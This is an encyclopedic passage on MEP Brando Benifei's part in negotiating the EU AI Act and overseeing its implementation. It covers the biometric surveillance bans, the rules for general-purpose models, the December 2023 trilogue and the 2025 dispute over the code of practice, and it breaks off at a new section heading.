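# Brando Benifei on negotiating and enforcing the EU AI Act

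## Benifei and Parliament's position on the AI Act, 2021 to June 2023

Brando Benifei (born 1 January 1986 in La Spezia) is an Italian politician from the centre-left Democratic Party who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2014, in the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) group. He is best known for his part in the AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI systems and models according to the risk they pose. He and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache led Parliament's negotiations on it. Benifei spent his first term on the employment committee and moved to the Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee in 2019. According to the European Commission's short official biography, *Brando Benifei*, he also headed the Democratic Party's delegation while he worked on the Act. In *The European AI Act*, Benifei (2024) credits his work on the Act for *The Parliament Magazine*'s prize for best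 Member of the 2019–2024 term. After his re-election in 2024, he became his group's coordinator on international trade and chair of Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States.

### The Commission's proposal and the two rapporteurs

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the bill for a new EU law. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, then each settle a position on it. Negotiators for the three institutions work out a common text in closed meetings known as trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must both approve the result. Inside Parliament, a committee takes charge of the bill and names one of its members as rapporteur. The rapporteur writes the first amendments, negotiates everyone else's with "shadow rapporteurs" from the other political groups, and speaks for Parliament in the trilogues. The job is influential, but a rapporteur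 needs a majority at every stage, and no group had one in the 705-seat Parliament.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorted AI systems into four tiers of risk, mainly by their use. Uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, would be illegal. High-risk uses, such as hiring, would be legal under strict requirements. Limited-risk systems would have transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems would have almost no duties. The Commission put real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces (such as live facial recognition) in the top tier, but with three exemptions for the police (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, 2023). Most of the later argument in Parliament was about those exemptions.

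Parliament began work on the AI Act late. Several committees objected to the Internal Market Committee leading alone, Table.Media reported in *AI regulation* (2021), and the dispute lasted seven months. On 1 December 2021 the leaders of the political groups ended it by splitting the lead between that committee and the Civil Liberties Committee, according to a second Table.Media article, also titled *AI regulation* (2021). Each committee supplied a rapporteur. Benifei, a socialist, came from Internal Market, which handles markets and consumer issues, and Tudorache, of the liberal Renew Europe group, came from Civil Liberties, which handles policing and rights. Their first statements, in the European Parliament's press notice *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), were very similar. Both promised to protect fundamental rights and help innovation, and Benifei singled out small companies and start-ups.

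### The draft report of April 2022

The co-rapporteurs dated their first text 20 April 2022. Its explanatory statement described the contents as the points on which the two "could easily agree" (European Parliament, 2022). They added predictive policing to the banned practices because it violates the presumption of innocence. They expanded the high-risk list to include systems that shape children's development, influence or count votes, triage patients, or decide who can get health and life insurance. Public authorities would have to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, and people would get remedies when a system infringed their rights.

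The co-rapporteurs also made a concession to industry by changing the Commission's strict requirement for "error-free" training data into an aim that developers should pursue as far as possible.

Benifei and Tudorache left out of their draft what they could not easily agree on. EDRi's *The European Parliament must go further to empower people*, a response from a network of digital rights groups, listed the gaps. The draft had no new limits on remote biometric identification and no ban on emotion recognition. Its ban on predictive policing covered forecasts about individuals but not about neighbourhoods. It also did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment, a check before use of how a high-risk system may affect the people concerned. EDRi nevertheless expected Parliament to take a stricter position on biometrics, partly because Benifei had already publicly supported a ban. He and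 Tudorache filled most of these gaps over the following year.

### What the two groups wanted

S&D and Renew mostly agreed on surveillance. *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*, the S&D Group's statement on the final vote, lists the group's priorities: the bans on live facial recognition, predictive policing and emotion recognition, the impact assessment, and a duty on employers to involve trade unions before bringing AI into the workplace. In the plenary debate, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), Renew shadow rapporteur Svenja Hahn opposed facial recognition in public just as firmly. But she also wanted room for companies to experiment, and quality standards for general-purpose AI instead of bans or a high-risk label. Neither group was unanimous. In written statements attached to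 the debate, Renew's Andrus Ansip opposed a total ban on live facial recognition, and S&D's Mihai Tudose complained that the text did not always strike the best balance between rights and the fight against crime and terrorism.

Members tabled about 3,300 amendments, according to Commission Vice-President Margrethe Vestager, and the co-rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs spent more than a year condensing them. Under one compromise, a system in an area on the high-risk list would not automatically count as high-risk. A developer who saw no significant risk in it could ask the national authorities for an exception, Benifei told L'Hostis (2023) in the radio interview *Plénière au Parlement*. Kateřina Konečná of the Left group attacked this exception in the debate, arguing that any system that decides on hiring or dismissal is always high-risk. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European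 People's Party (EPP), made the opposite complaint, telling DW in *EU* (2023) that most of his colleagues let fear guide them and that companies would take their development elsewhere.

By late April 2023 the negotiators had a deal. All groups would have to support it "without the possibility of tabling alternative amendments", according to an unnamed member quoted in Digital Watch's *European Parliament moves closer to adoption of AI Act* (2023).

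### The biometric ban

At a meeting with campaigners while Parliament was still working on its position, Benifei argued for a complete ban. *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, a release by Patrick Breyer, the German Pirate Party member who chaired the meeting, quotes him. Benifei said the Commission's ban did not cover private spaces or identification after the event from recorded footage, and that it made exceptions for some criminal investigations. He wanted all of these gaps closed, partly for tactical reasons. He said Parliament should ask for a comprehensive ban "knowing that the Council has a very different stance".

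Even Parliament did not give him quite that much. Its text banned real-time identification in public without exception, but it let the police identify people after the event to prosecute a serious crime, with a court's authorisation. This was a concession to the EPP, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. The EPP also got a separate committee vote on the ban on real-time identification, and lost it. Biometric Update, a trade news site, gives the result as 57 to 36, with 10 abstentions.

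The two committees approved the whole text the same day, 11 May 2023, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's release on the vote, *AI Act*, sets out the other bans. The text now banned predictive policing whether it relied on profiling, past offences or location, which addressed EDRi's point about neighbourhoods. It banned emotion recognition only in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and schools. Members also banned systems that sort people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity or religion, and the bulk collection of facial images to build recognition databases.

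Parliament now required companies and public authorities to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk systems. Benifei told the plenary that the assessment had to consider the specific context of use, as a further safeguard for vulnerable groups. A system's developer cannot do this alone, because the same software may be harmless in one office and discriminatory in another. Parliament also wanted people to have the right to complain to a national authority and to get an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. It wanted the AI Office to be an independent EU body, but the final law made it a department of the Commission.

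### ChatGPT and the duties for foundation models

The biggest addition to the text, rules for general-purpose AI, was something neither co-rapporteur had planned. In their 2022 explanatory statement, they said that general-purpose AI should not escape the law, but their draft contained no amendments on it, as the think tank Open Future noted. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it had 100 million users within two months. The Council settled its position in December, before the subject came to dominate the debate. In April 2023, DW reported that it was still unclear whether the bill would cover ChatGPT. The Act's tiers depended on a system's purpose, and a chatbot that can draft a poem or screen a job applicant has no single purpose. Tudorache admitted in plenary that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm", and Benifei called ChatGPT "a wake-up call".

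Their answer was a separate set of duties for the models underneath such products, whatever their use. The text called them foundation models. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, gives the definition: a model trained on broad data at scale, with general output in view, that developers can adapt to many distinct tasks. The final law speaks of general-purpose AI models instead. Under Parliament's text, the provider of a foundation model would have to:

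- assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
- meet requirements on design, information for others who build on the model, and environmental impact;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that AI had made the content, design the models not to generate illegal content, and publish a detailed summary of the copyrighted data they had used for training. Benifei told L'Hostis that the summary was needed because authors who think a company has infringed their rights must know what it used before they can ask for compensation. Publishing a summary would not itself settle whether the training was lawful.

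These duties were lighter than those for high-risk systems, but the law firm Fieldfisher still called them extremely far-reaching. It judged that if they had applied immediately, models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market. The Commission did not expect the Act to apply before 2026, but Fieldfisher's assessment suggests that the draft went far beyond what companies were doing in the spring of 2023.

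Italy, Benifei's own country, had meanwhile acted under an older law. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there. The Garante saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train the model, The Daily Dot reported in *Italy is leading the fight against AI* (2023). The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set conditions including an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI restored the service after almost a month.

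Some Italian researchers and entrepreneurs petitioned for ChatGPT's return, and critics argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, was too old for such systems. Benifei told The Daily Dot that the GDPR was "not too dated" and that national authorities could interpret it effectively. He added that the AI Act would keep the GDPR as the rule, with very few exceptions, one of which would let developers use sensitive data to correct bias. He was defending the authority's legal basis for suspending the service, but did not say whether the suspension had been wise.

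### The plenary vote of June 2023

In early June the EPP tabled amendments that reopened the biometric ban. They would have let the police use live identification to find missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or locate suspects in serious crimes, much as the Commission had first proposed. Agence Europe reported surprise in Parliament, since the EPP had already won its exception for recorded footage.

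Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, argued for the amendments on 13 June by saying that 76 per cent of abducted children who do not survive die within the first three hours. Benifei had opened the debate by prioritising existing risks over warnings about extinction, citing these cameras as one example. He argued that they had no proven security benefit, while there was proof of abuse, discrimination and error, above all against women, children and people who are not white. He also named Italy's interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, among those whose words on the subject worried him. In his closing speech he said the exception for recorded footage already let the police act "when the worst happens", under a judge's control.

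Neither man fully answered the other's argument. Lenaers's figure shows that time matters, but not that live cameras find children. Benifei's exception would help after an abduction, because it is a serious crime, but would not help prevent an attack, and he cited no study in the chamber to support his claim about security. His stronger argument was that the cameras affect everyone else, since a system searching for one face has to scan every face that passes.

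On 14 June Members kept the ban by 335 votes to 235, Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso reported. They also voted down, by 327 to 233, an EPP passage saying that the benefits of live identification could outweigh its risks in extraordinary circumstances. "It's better to respect pacts", Benifei said afterwards. "Otherwise, you lose face." The April deal gave him some grounds for saying so. Members did, however, reject a proposal to ban automated surveillance of people's behaviour in public, by 306 votes to 277, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023).

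Parliament then adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Because the law would not apply before the 2024 European elections, Benifei suggested bringing the rules on foundation models and generative AI into force early. He called this a personal opinion, as Agence Europe noted in *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*.

The first trilogue began that evening. Benifei told L'Hostis that he expected tough talks, especially on the bans, where the governments were divided and many wanted the cameras. He had found the governments fairly supportive on generative AI so far, but he could not rule out that lobbying would change their minds.

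## The trilogue and the final law, June 2023 to May 2024

The governments' early support on generative AI did not last. By November 2023 the EU's three largest economies opposed Parliament's plan to put duties on all foundation models. TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* reported that the Commission, acting as broker, had suggested two tiers, with light rules for most models and stricter ones for the most capable. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and so negotiated for the governments, made a similar proposal. On 10 November France and Germany asked for the proposal to be withdrawn, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have given the Act a 10 per cent chance at most.

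### Codes of conduct or binding duties

Italy joined France and Germany on 18 November. The three countries set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). Developers of foundation models would follow codes of conduct, and their one mandatory task would be to publish a "model card" for each model. The card would describe the model's capabilities and limits, including its number of parameters, its intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards, and the authority would make suspected breaches public. There would be no sanctions at first. Sanctions could follow only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period, and only after a further impact assessment.

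The three governments argued that the risks come from how AI is used, not from the technology itself. They did not want to write "un-tested norms" into law, and they feared that paperwork would hold back European companies. They also rejected the two-tier plan outright. France and Germany had particular companies in mind. According to TIME, Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, worried that very large firms could cope with the Act while smaller ones such as Germany's Aleph Alpha might not. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a part-owner of and adviser to the Paris start-up Mistral, said the Act could "kill" the company. Yet in May 2022, when France chaired the Council, it had proposed regulating foundation models whatever their use.

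Benifei had been flexible about the form of the rules. On 15 November he said that negotiators might break the deadlock by leaving the details to later implementing acts, though "delegating is not the desired scenario" (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). But he would not accept voluntary codes in place of rules, and told Briganti (2023), a reporter for the Italian news agency ANSA, "We are not prepared to accept light self-regulation for the most powerful models." He wanted clear duties backed by sanctions. He cited OpenAI, whose board had just dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, as proof of how unstable the companies developing these models could be. The paper, he said, contained "no incentive to respect self-imposed rules". That was a little unfair, since the governments did propose publicity and possible later sanctions, but a developer could have broken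 the code repeatedly before facing any sanction. In the same interview, he was open to applying the rules to fewer models.

In a March 2024 interview with Baccini (*Benifei*, 2024), Benifei gave a better answer to the argument that the law should regulate only the uses of AI. He said that rules on models also protect the companies that build products on them, because those companies need certainty about how the models work and whether they are safe. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data. If the law regulated only the hiring tool, the firm would be responsible for faults it could not see or fix.

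Even Voss, who thought the Act too strict, said Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. On 19 November the Commission proposed a softer version of its two-tier approach, with only a non-binding code for the most powerful models. Two officials told TIME that they expected negotiations to centre on this version, but the final law was stricter.

### The rules the negotiators agreed for models

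The compromise kept the two tiers and made both binding. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model and test it against deliberate attacks;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission;
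- ensure cybersecurity;
- report on energy efficiency.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations in total. At the time, only GPT-4 was thought to exceed this threshold, according to sources in The Irish Times' *EU agrees ‘historic’ deal with world’s first laws to regulate AI* (2023). The law kept codes in a smaller role, as a way for providers of the strongest models to show that they comply until official standards exist.

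Spain had proposed dropping the exemptions for open-source models, whose code is freely available. The final law keeps a partial one. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk, but they must still meet the copyright duties.

Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed, and Parliament did win on making the rules binding. Benifei got enforceable duties for the strongest models and the training summary he had defended in June, and he later said that the environmental provisions had survived much opposition. In *La costruzione dell'AI Act* (Benifei, 2025), his account of the negotiations, he also takes credit for sparing open-source and non-commercial developers disproportionate burdens. Parliament lost more on scope, since only providers in the top tier, rather than all providers, now have to assess and reduce risks.

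### The talks of 6 to 8 December 2023

Parliament had begun to give way on police surveillance before the last trilogue. At the IAPP's congress in mid-November, Benifei said Parliament "can't concede too much on law enforcement", which left room for some concessions. Digital Watch's *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook’s law enforcement section* reported that he and Tudorache had also circulated a counter-proposal that would let the police search for specific victims. Biometric Update described an emerging deal in which governments would get some live identification and looser rules for police and armed forces, and in return the Act would restrict the companies that scrape faces from the internet.

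On Wednesday 6 December, minutes before the talks began, Benifei spoke by video link at a Eunews event (Eunews, 2023). He expressed "moderate optimism" and said he was ready to make "some openings" to the governments' requests for exceptions, but he wanted independent supervision "so that the state does not control itself". Bloomberg's *Europe Puts Stake in the Ground With First Pact to Regulate AI* (2023) reports that the negotiators started in mid-afternoon and worked through the night, that some dozed off, and that a self-service coffee machine broke from overuse. They settled the rules on general-purpose models in this session. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) cites an official who was present as saying that they turned to the bans only at six in the morning.

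The negotiators stopped early on Thursday afternoon, after 22 hours, without a deal. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, did not want a break over the weekend that would give lobbyists more time, so they agreed to meet again the next morning.

Henning published the Council's proposed text on prohibitions from the talks in *The Member States' Wish List*. The governments wanted to let the police sort people by race, religion or political opinion where there was a direct link to a specific crime or threat. They accepted a ban on emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, and they wanted to treat facial recognition on recorded footage as a high-risk use, without the court authorisation that Parliament demanded. The proposals split Parliament's side. Tudorache supported them at least for a time, according to reports that Henning cites, and so did Iratxe García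 Pérez, the Spanish leader of Benifei's own S&D group, whose party governed Spain and wanted a success for its Council presidency. Benifei opposed them. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a counter-list with more bans.

The talks resumed at nine on Friday morning and ended shortly before midnight, after about 37 hours in total. Agence Europe judged that the Council had won this second session. The governments had secured exceptions to the ban on live identification, and emotion recognition stayed legal for police and border guards. Parliament had wanted a broad ban on predictive policing, but the agreed ban covered only some predictions about individuals. Parliament did win bans on scraping faces to build recognition databases and on using biometrics to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation, although Maggiore and colleagues found that the second ban has an exception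 for the police.

Asked that night whether the deal had everything he wanted, Benifei called it "very very good" and said Parliament had accepted some compromises, according to Michigan Public's *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023).

### What the police may still do

The final law bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, except for three purposes:

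- to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of crime, where the national maximum sentence is at least four years.

A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, and the police must limit it in time and place. They must also first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and, as a rule, register the system in the EU database, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In an emergency, they can start using the system and request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data, according to the recital reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. No decision that harms someone's legal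 position may be based on the system's output alone.

Benifei defended this outcome in his March 2024 interview with Baccini. He said Parliament "had to be open" to some uses to get an agreement, and admitted that this was not the total ban it had voted for. But he called the result "objectively" a victory, much closer to Parliament's position than to the Council's. He said a magistrate would have to authorise each use and data protection authorities would supervise it. The police could use the terrorism exception only if an attack had already happened or was certain and imminent, and never to look for potential terrorists, he said.

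The adopted wording is looser than he suggested. It also covers a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack, according to the text of Article 5 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and a foreseeable attack does not have to be certain or imminent. The result was also fairly close to what the Council had asked for. The text that Henning published already contained the same three purposes, the four-year threshold, the impact assessment and the judicial authorisation. It allowed 48 hours for approval after an emergency and listed 19 kinds of crime, while the law allows 24 hours and lists 16. Some of the safeguards in Henning's text probably came from Parliament, since it drew on earlier discussions with Parliament's negotiators. Still, the three purposes are much the same as those in the EPP amendments that Benifei had helped to defeat in June.

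Benifei had a stronger case about Italy, where the interior minister, Piantedosi, had started experiments with biometric cameras and predictive systems. Benifei said the new bans would force the minister to end them. In ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023), he described Parliament as "an insurmountable wall" against governments that wanted more freedom to monitor and profile citizens. The ban on live facial recognition had three exceptions, but police could not legally use the technology for general surveillance.

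Parliament then accepted weaker limits on police searches of recorded footage. The December deal allowed the police to search it only for a person convicted or suspected of a serious crime. According to *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, a statement by the campaign coalition Reclaim Your Face, the governments had that limit removed in the technical meetings that followed, and a vague link to the "threat" of a crime could now be enough. Renew's Svenja Hahn protested that the draft of 22 December let the police run such searches without court approval, as Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* reported. The adopted law does require approval by a court or an administrative authority, except when the police first identify a potential suspect.

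### Impact assessments, high-risk status, labels and national security

The fundamental rights impact assessment became law, and the European Parliament counted its extension to banking and insurance as a success. Parliament had wanted every user of a high-risk system to do an assessment, but outside those two sectors the law requires one only from public bodies and private firms that provide public services. An ordinary company that uses AI to choose among job applicants does not have to do one.

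Article 6 of the final law lets developers decide for themselves whether a system in a listed area is high-risk, although Parliament had wanted them to ask the national authorities. A system is exempt from the strict requirements if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people is never exempt. Developers who use the exemption must document their reasoning and register the system, but an authority will discover a wrong classification only if it checks. Parliament's legal service objected to the "high level of subjectivity left to companies" in a working document that Maggiore and colleagues obtained.

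Parliament did better on labelling. The final law keeps the disclosure duty Parliament had asked for. It also requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is one.

Parliament lost the fight over the national security exclusion, which a source there described to Maggiore and colleagues as "one of the toughest". Parliament had been willing to exclude military systems, but it wanted the Act to cover the police and other civilian authorities even when they acted for national security. France's representative told the other governments in November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained. The final text exempts both fields, even when a private contractor does the work.

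The exclusion also weakens the safeguards on live identification. When a government invokes national security, the Act requires no judge's approval, registration or impact assessment. This leaves the state to control itself, which Benifei had said on 6 December he wanted to prevent. Other laws still apply, and Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the Act does not make a practice legal, because national constitutions also protect fundamental rights.

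### Early compliance and the 2024 elections

Benifei wanted companies to start complying before the law required it. A week after the plenary vote of June 2023, he was planning to ask the Council to apply part of the Act early, such as the rules on generative AI, according to Mangin's *Brando Benifei plans to raise issue of its early partial implementation*. He had first made a suggestion of this kind in the context of the 2024 European elections. In the remarks Mangin quotes, he said more generally that AI should strengthen democracies, without mentioning the elections.

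In November 2023 the Commission launched the AI Pact, a scheme in which companies promise to meet some of the Act's requirements early. *The world's first legislation on artificial intelligence developments and uses* (Baccini, 2023) linked the pact to the elections, but in Baccini's words, not Benifei's. By March 2024 Benifei wanted the EU and its member states to pay companies for complying early, and said this "should start now".

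Benifei got some of what he had wanted in the final timetable. The bans would apply six months after the Act entered into force, the rules on general-purpose models after twelve months, and most other provisions after two years. All these dates fell after the June 2024 elections.

### The critics and Benifei's replies

Digital rights groups thought Parliament had conceded far too much. Amnesty International said the EU had "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance", ANSA reported. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another rights group, told the Associated Press that "huge flaws" would remain whatever Parliament had won in the final talks. Campaigners also complained of weak protection for migrants. Reclaim Your Face argued that the Act would make practices it should have banned legitimate by setting EU-wide conditions for them for the first time.

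Benifei answered in the Baccini interview that the exceptions are narrow enough for courts to recognise an abuse and stop it. This works best when someone asks a judge before using a system, because people who don't know it scanned them can't complain afterwards. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, told Maggiore and colleagues that oversight mostly starts after the violation, and that the people affected often lack the means or the trust to bring a complaint.

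Industry made the opposite criticism. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association, cited Commission data to argue that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI product on the market. It wanted the rules for foundation models limited to transparency standards. After the deal, Voss said that innovation would now happen elsewhere and that "here we missed our chance."

Benifei told the consultancy Publyon that Europe had fallen behind the United States and China before the Act existed, because of weaker investment, research and access to data. He added that the rules also bind foreign companies that sell in Europe, and that businesses check their own high-risk systems in most cases, which limits bureaucracy. New firms could use regulatory sandboxes to develop and test a product under an authority's supervision before they have to meet every rule.

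Benifei was right that the Act cannot explain a gap that came before it, but he conceded that whether it would widen the gap depended on what the EU did next about computing power, capital and industrial policy. Even under equal rules, a company the size of Google can spread €300,000 in costs over many more sales than a firm of 50 people can, which was Habeck's worry. Benifei offered no estimate of how much the sandboxes would save.

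He was more combative about Mistral. The company had lobbied for looser rules in the name of European developers, then announced a partnership with Microsoft after the deal. Benifei told Baccini that "perhaps there were other interests" behind the pressure. He had no proof of this, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had told TIME that regulating models would help the big American companies. But the partnership made it harder to present lighter rules as a defence of European independence.

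### The final votes

France and Germany raised concerns about the text until the end of January 2024, and some feared that the Act would fail at the last stage. After another round of talks, the member states' ambassadors approved it on 2 February (EMEA Tribune). Parliament's two lead committees approved it on 13 February, by 71 votes to 8 with 7 abstentions. "Now we must move forward with implementation," Benifei said that day (Baccini, 2024, *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*).

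The plenary adopted the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and Benifei called it "a historic day", Euronews (2024) reported. More members voted for it than had voted for Parliament's stricter text in June 2023, so the co-rapporteurs kept their majority despite the concessions. The Council gave final approval on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU.

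## Monitoring the Act and the code of practice, 2024 to 2025

The AI Act sets out many duties in general terms and leaves the Commission to supply the detail, mainly through guidelines and, for general-purpose models, a code of practice. Parliament does not vote on either. Benifei's job as rapporteur ended when the law passed, so from the summer of 2024 he could only try to influence these documents from outside.

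### The working group

The Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees, which had led Parliament's work on the Act, formed a joint working group in 2024 to oversee its implementation. According to CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation*, they were worried about how openly the Commission was staffing the AI Office and how much say civil society would have. Benifei became co-chair for Internal Market in October 2024, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, became co-chair for Civil Liberties. Only Benifei had negotiated the law, as McNamara had entered the European Parliament that July, according to Kroet's *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*. The other members include Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, and Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate. The Legal Affairs Committee also asked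 for a place.

Kroet expected most of the group's discussions to be closed to the public. Outsiders learn about them mainly from the co-chairs' reports to their committees, which were roughly monthly in the first half of 2025. At the first meeting, on 24 October 2024, members asked the AI Office for a list of everyone taking part in drafting the code, and for a chance to comment on the first draft. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act’s early days* that Benifei said missteps at this stage might be "disastrous". Later guests included Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, who presented the AI omnibus in February 2026. A month later the group heard from Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, whose office enforces the Act against the EU's own institutions.

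The group can question officials and publish objections, but it cannot investigate or fine companies or make the Commission change a document. National authorities enforce most of the Act, while the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Office's powers, which range from requesting information to imposing fines, began only on 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute explained to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

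The guidelines on prohibited practices show how little the group could do. The Act's bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission was supposed to explain beforehand what they covered, but on 27 January it had still not published its guidelines. Stieffatre reports in *European Parliament’s monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources* that Benifei complained to the Internal Market Committee that the drafting was "not transparent", that nobody outside could see the latest version, and that the Commission was paying too little attention to warnings about harm to individuals. The Commission published the guidelines on 4 February, two days after companies and police forces had to start obeying the bans.

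### Who writes the code, and the first two drafts

The code of practice mattered to Benifei because it would turn the duties he had defended in the trilogue into specific tasks. His first dispute with the Commission was over who should write it. In July 2024 he and other MEPs signed a letter objecting to the Commission's plan to begin drafting with only the model providers. According to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), they feared that the companies would define the practices "on their own terms", and they wanted academics, civil society and other businesses involved from the start.

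They got most of this. Independent experts led the drafting in four working groups, and almost a thousand participants contributed. Some civil society groups still accused the AI Office of giving large American companies privileged access, while others praised the openness but found the pace too fast and the material too technical to follow, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders walked out in April 2025 over what it called the "exorbitant weight of industry".

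The Commission published the first draft of the code on 14 November 2024, and Benifei reported on it to the Internal Market Committee on 12 December. Stieffatre's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice* records three requests from the working group. The group wanted providers to be required to share enough information for others to check a model for bias and for compliance with data protection law. It asked the drafters to clarify their method for identifying systemic risks. It also wanted an independent expert to assess those risks and the provider's measures against them, since a company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in finding it safe.

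The second draft came out a week later, so the drafters had little time to act on any of this. In February 2025 Benifei told the committee that he still had "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data and about how much of that information would reach "downstream suppliers", according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. He had argued for regulating models partly because these firms, which build on someone else's model, need information, and a code that left them uninformed would have undermined that argument.

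### The letter of 25 March 2025

The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, caused the most serious conflict. It divided systemic risks into a list that every signatory had to assess and a second list "for potential consideration". Meyer (2025) compared the drafts in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The first draft treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second no longer named disinformation but kept large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values, such as election interference. Both included large-scale discrimination. The third put risks to democratic processes and to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination on the optional list. The official summary of changes described them as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

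On 25 March Benifei and seven others who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. One was Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Spanish presidency of the Council. The other six were current or former MEPs who had been shadow rapporteurs: Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune of the EPP, Petar Vitanov of S&D, Svenja Hahn of Renew, and Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens. Tudorache, who had left Parliament in 2024, did not sign.

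The letter, which Meyer published in full, relied on these passages of the Act:

- Article 3(65), the definition of systemic risk, covers negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
- Recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, gives examples that include harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and the spread of illegal or false content.
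- Article 1 makes the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the purpose of the whole law.
- Article 51 and Annex XIII set out how a model comes to count as one with systemic risk, either through its capabilities or through its size and reach.

From these the signatories argued that the drafters had mistakenly used the criteria for choosing models to choose among risks as well. Article 51 determines which models are covered. Once a model is covered, its provider must assess and reduce any systemic risk it may pose, and the signatories saw no basis for a further test of how severe or significant each kind of risk is. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the largest platforms, because of their reach, must assess a fixed set of risks.

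The signatories also made a constitutional argument, citing case C-355/10, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the legislature must lay down the essential rules on a subject itself and may not delegate them. If the choice of risks is essential, experts working for the Commission cannot make it. The signatories called the attempt "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty, and asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary. They warned that a provider of a powerful model might adopt extreme political positions or help foreign powers interfere in elections, and that the damage would grow as more people and businesses came to rely on AI.

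The court case is less relevant than the passages from the Act, because it concerned a binding measure and the code is voluntary. The claim that a code cannot narrow a law is also awkward, because if it is true, the third draft left the legal duty intact, and a provider that ignored discrimination could still be in breach of the Act. But the draft still posed a practical danger. The Commission promised companies that followed the code more legal certainty and less paperwork, so the AI Office would probably judge them mainly by what the code asked for and not enforce what it left out.

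Voss had thought the Act too strict, and Artigas had negotiated against Parliament, yet both agreed with Benifei about what the deal meant. Their agreement made his interpretation somewhat more credible, though a court would still start from the Act's wording.

### The case for a shorter list

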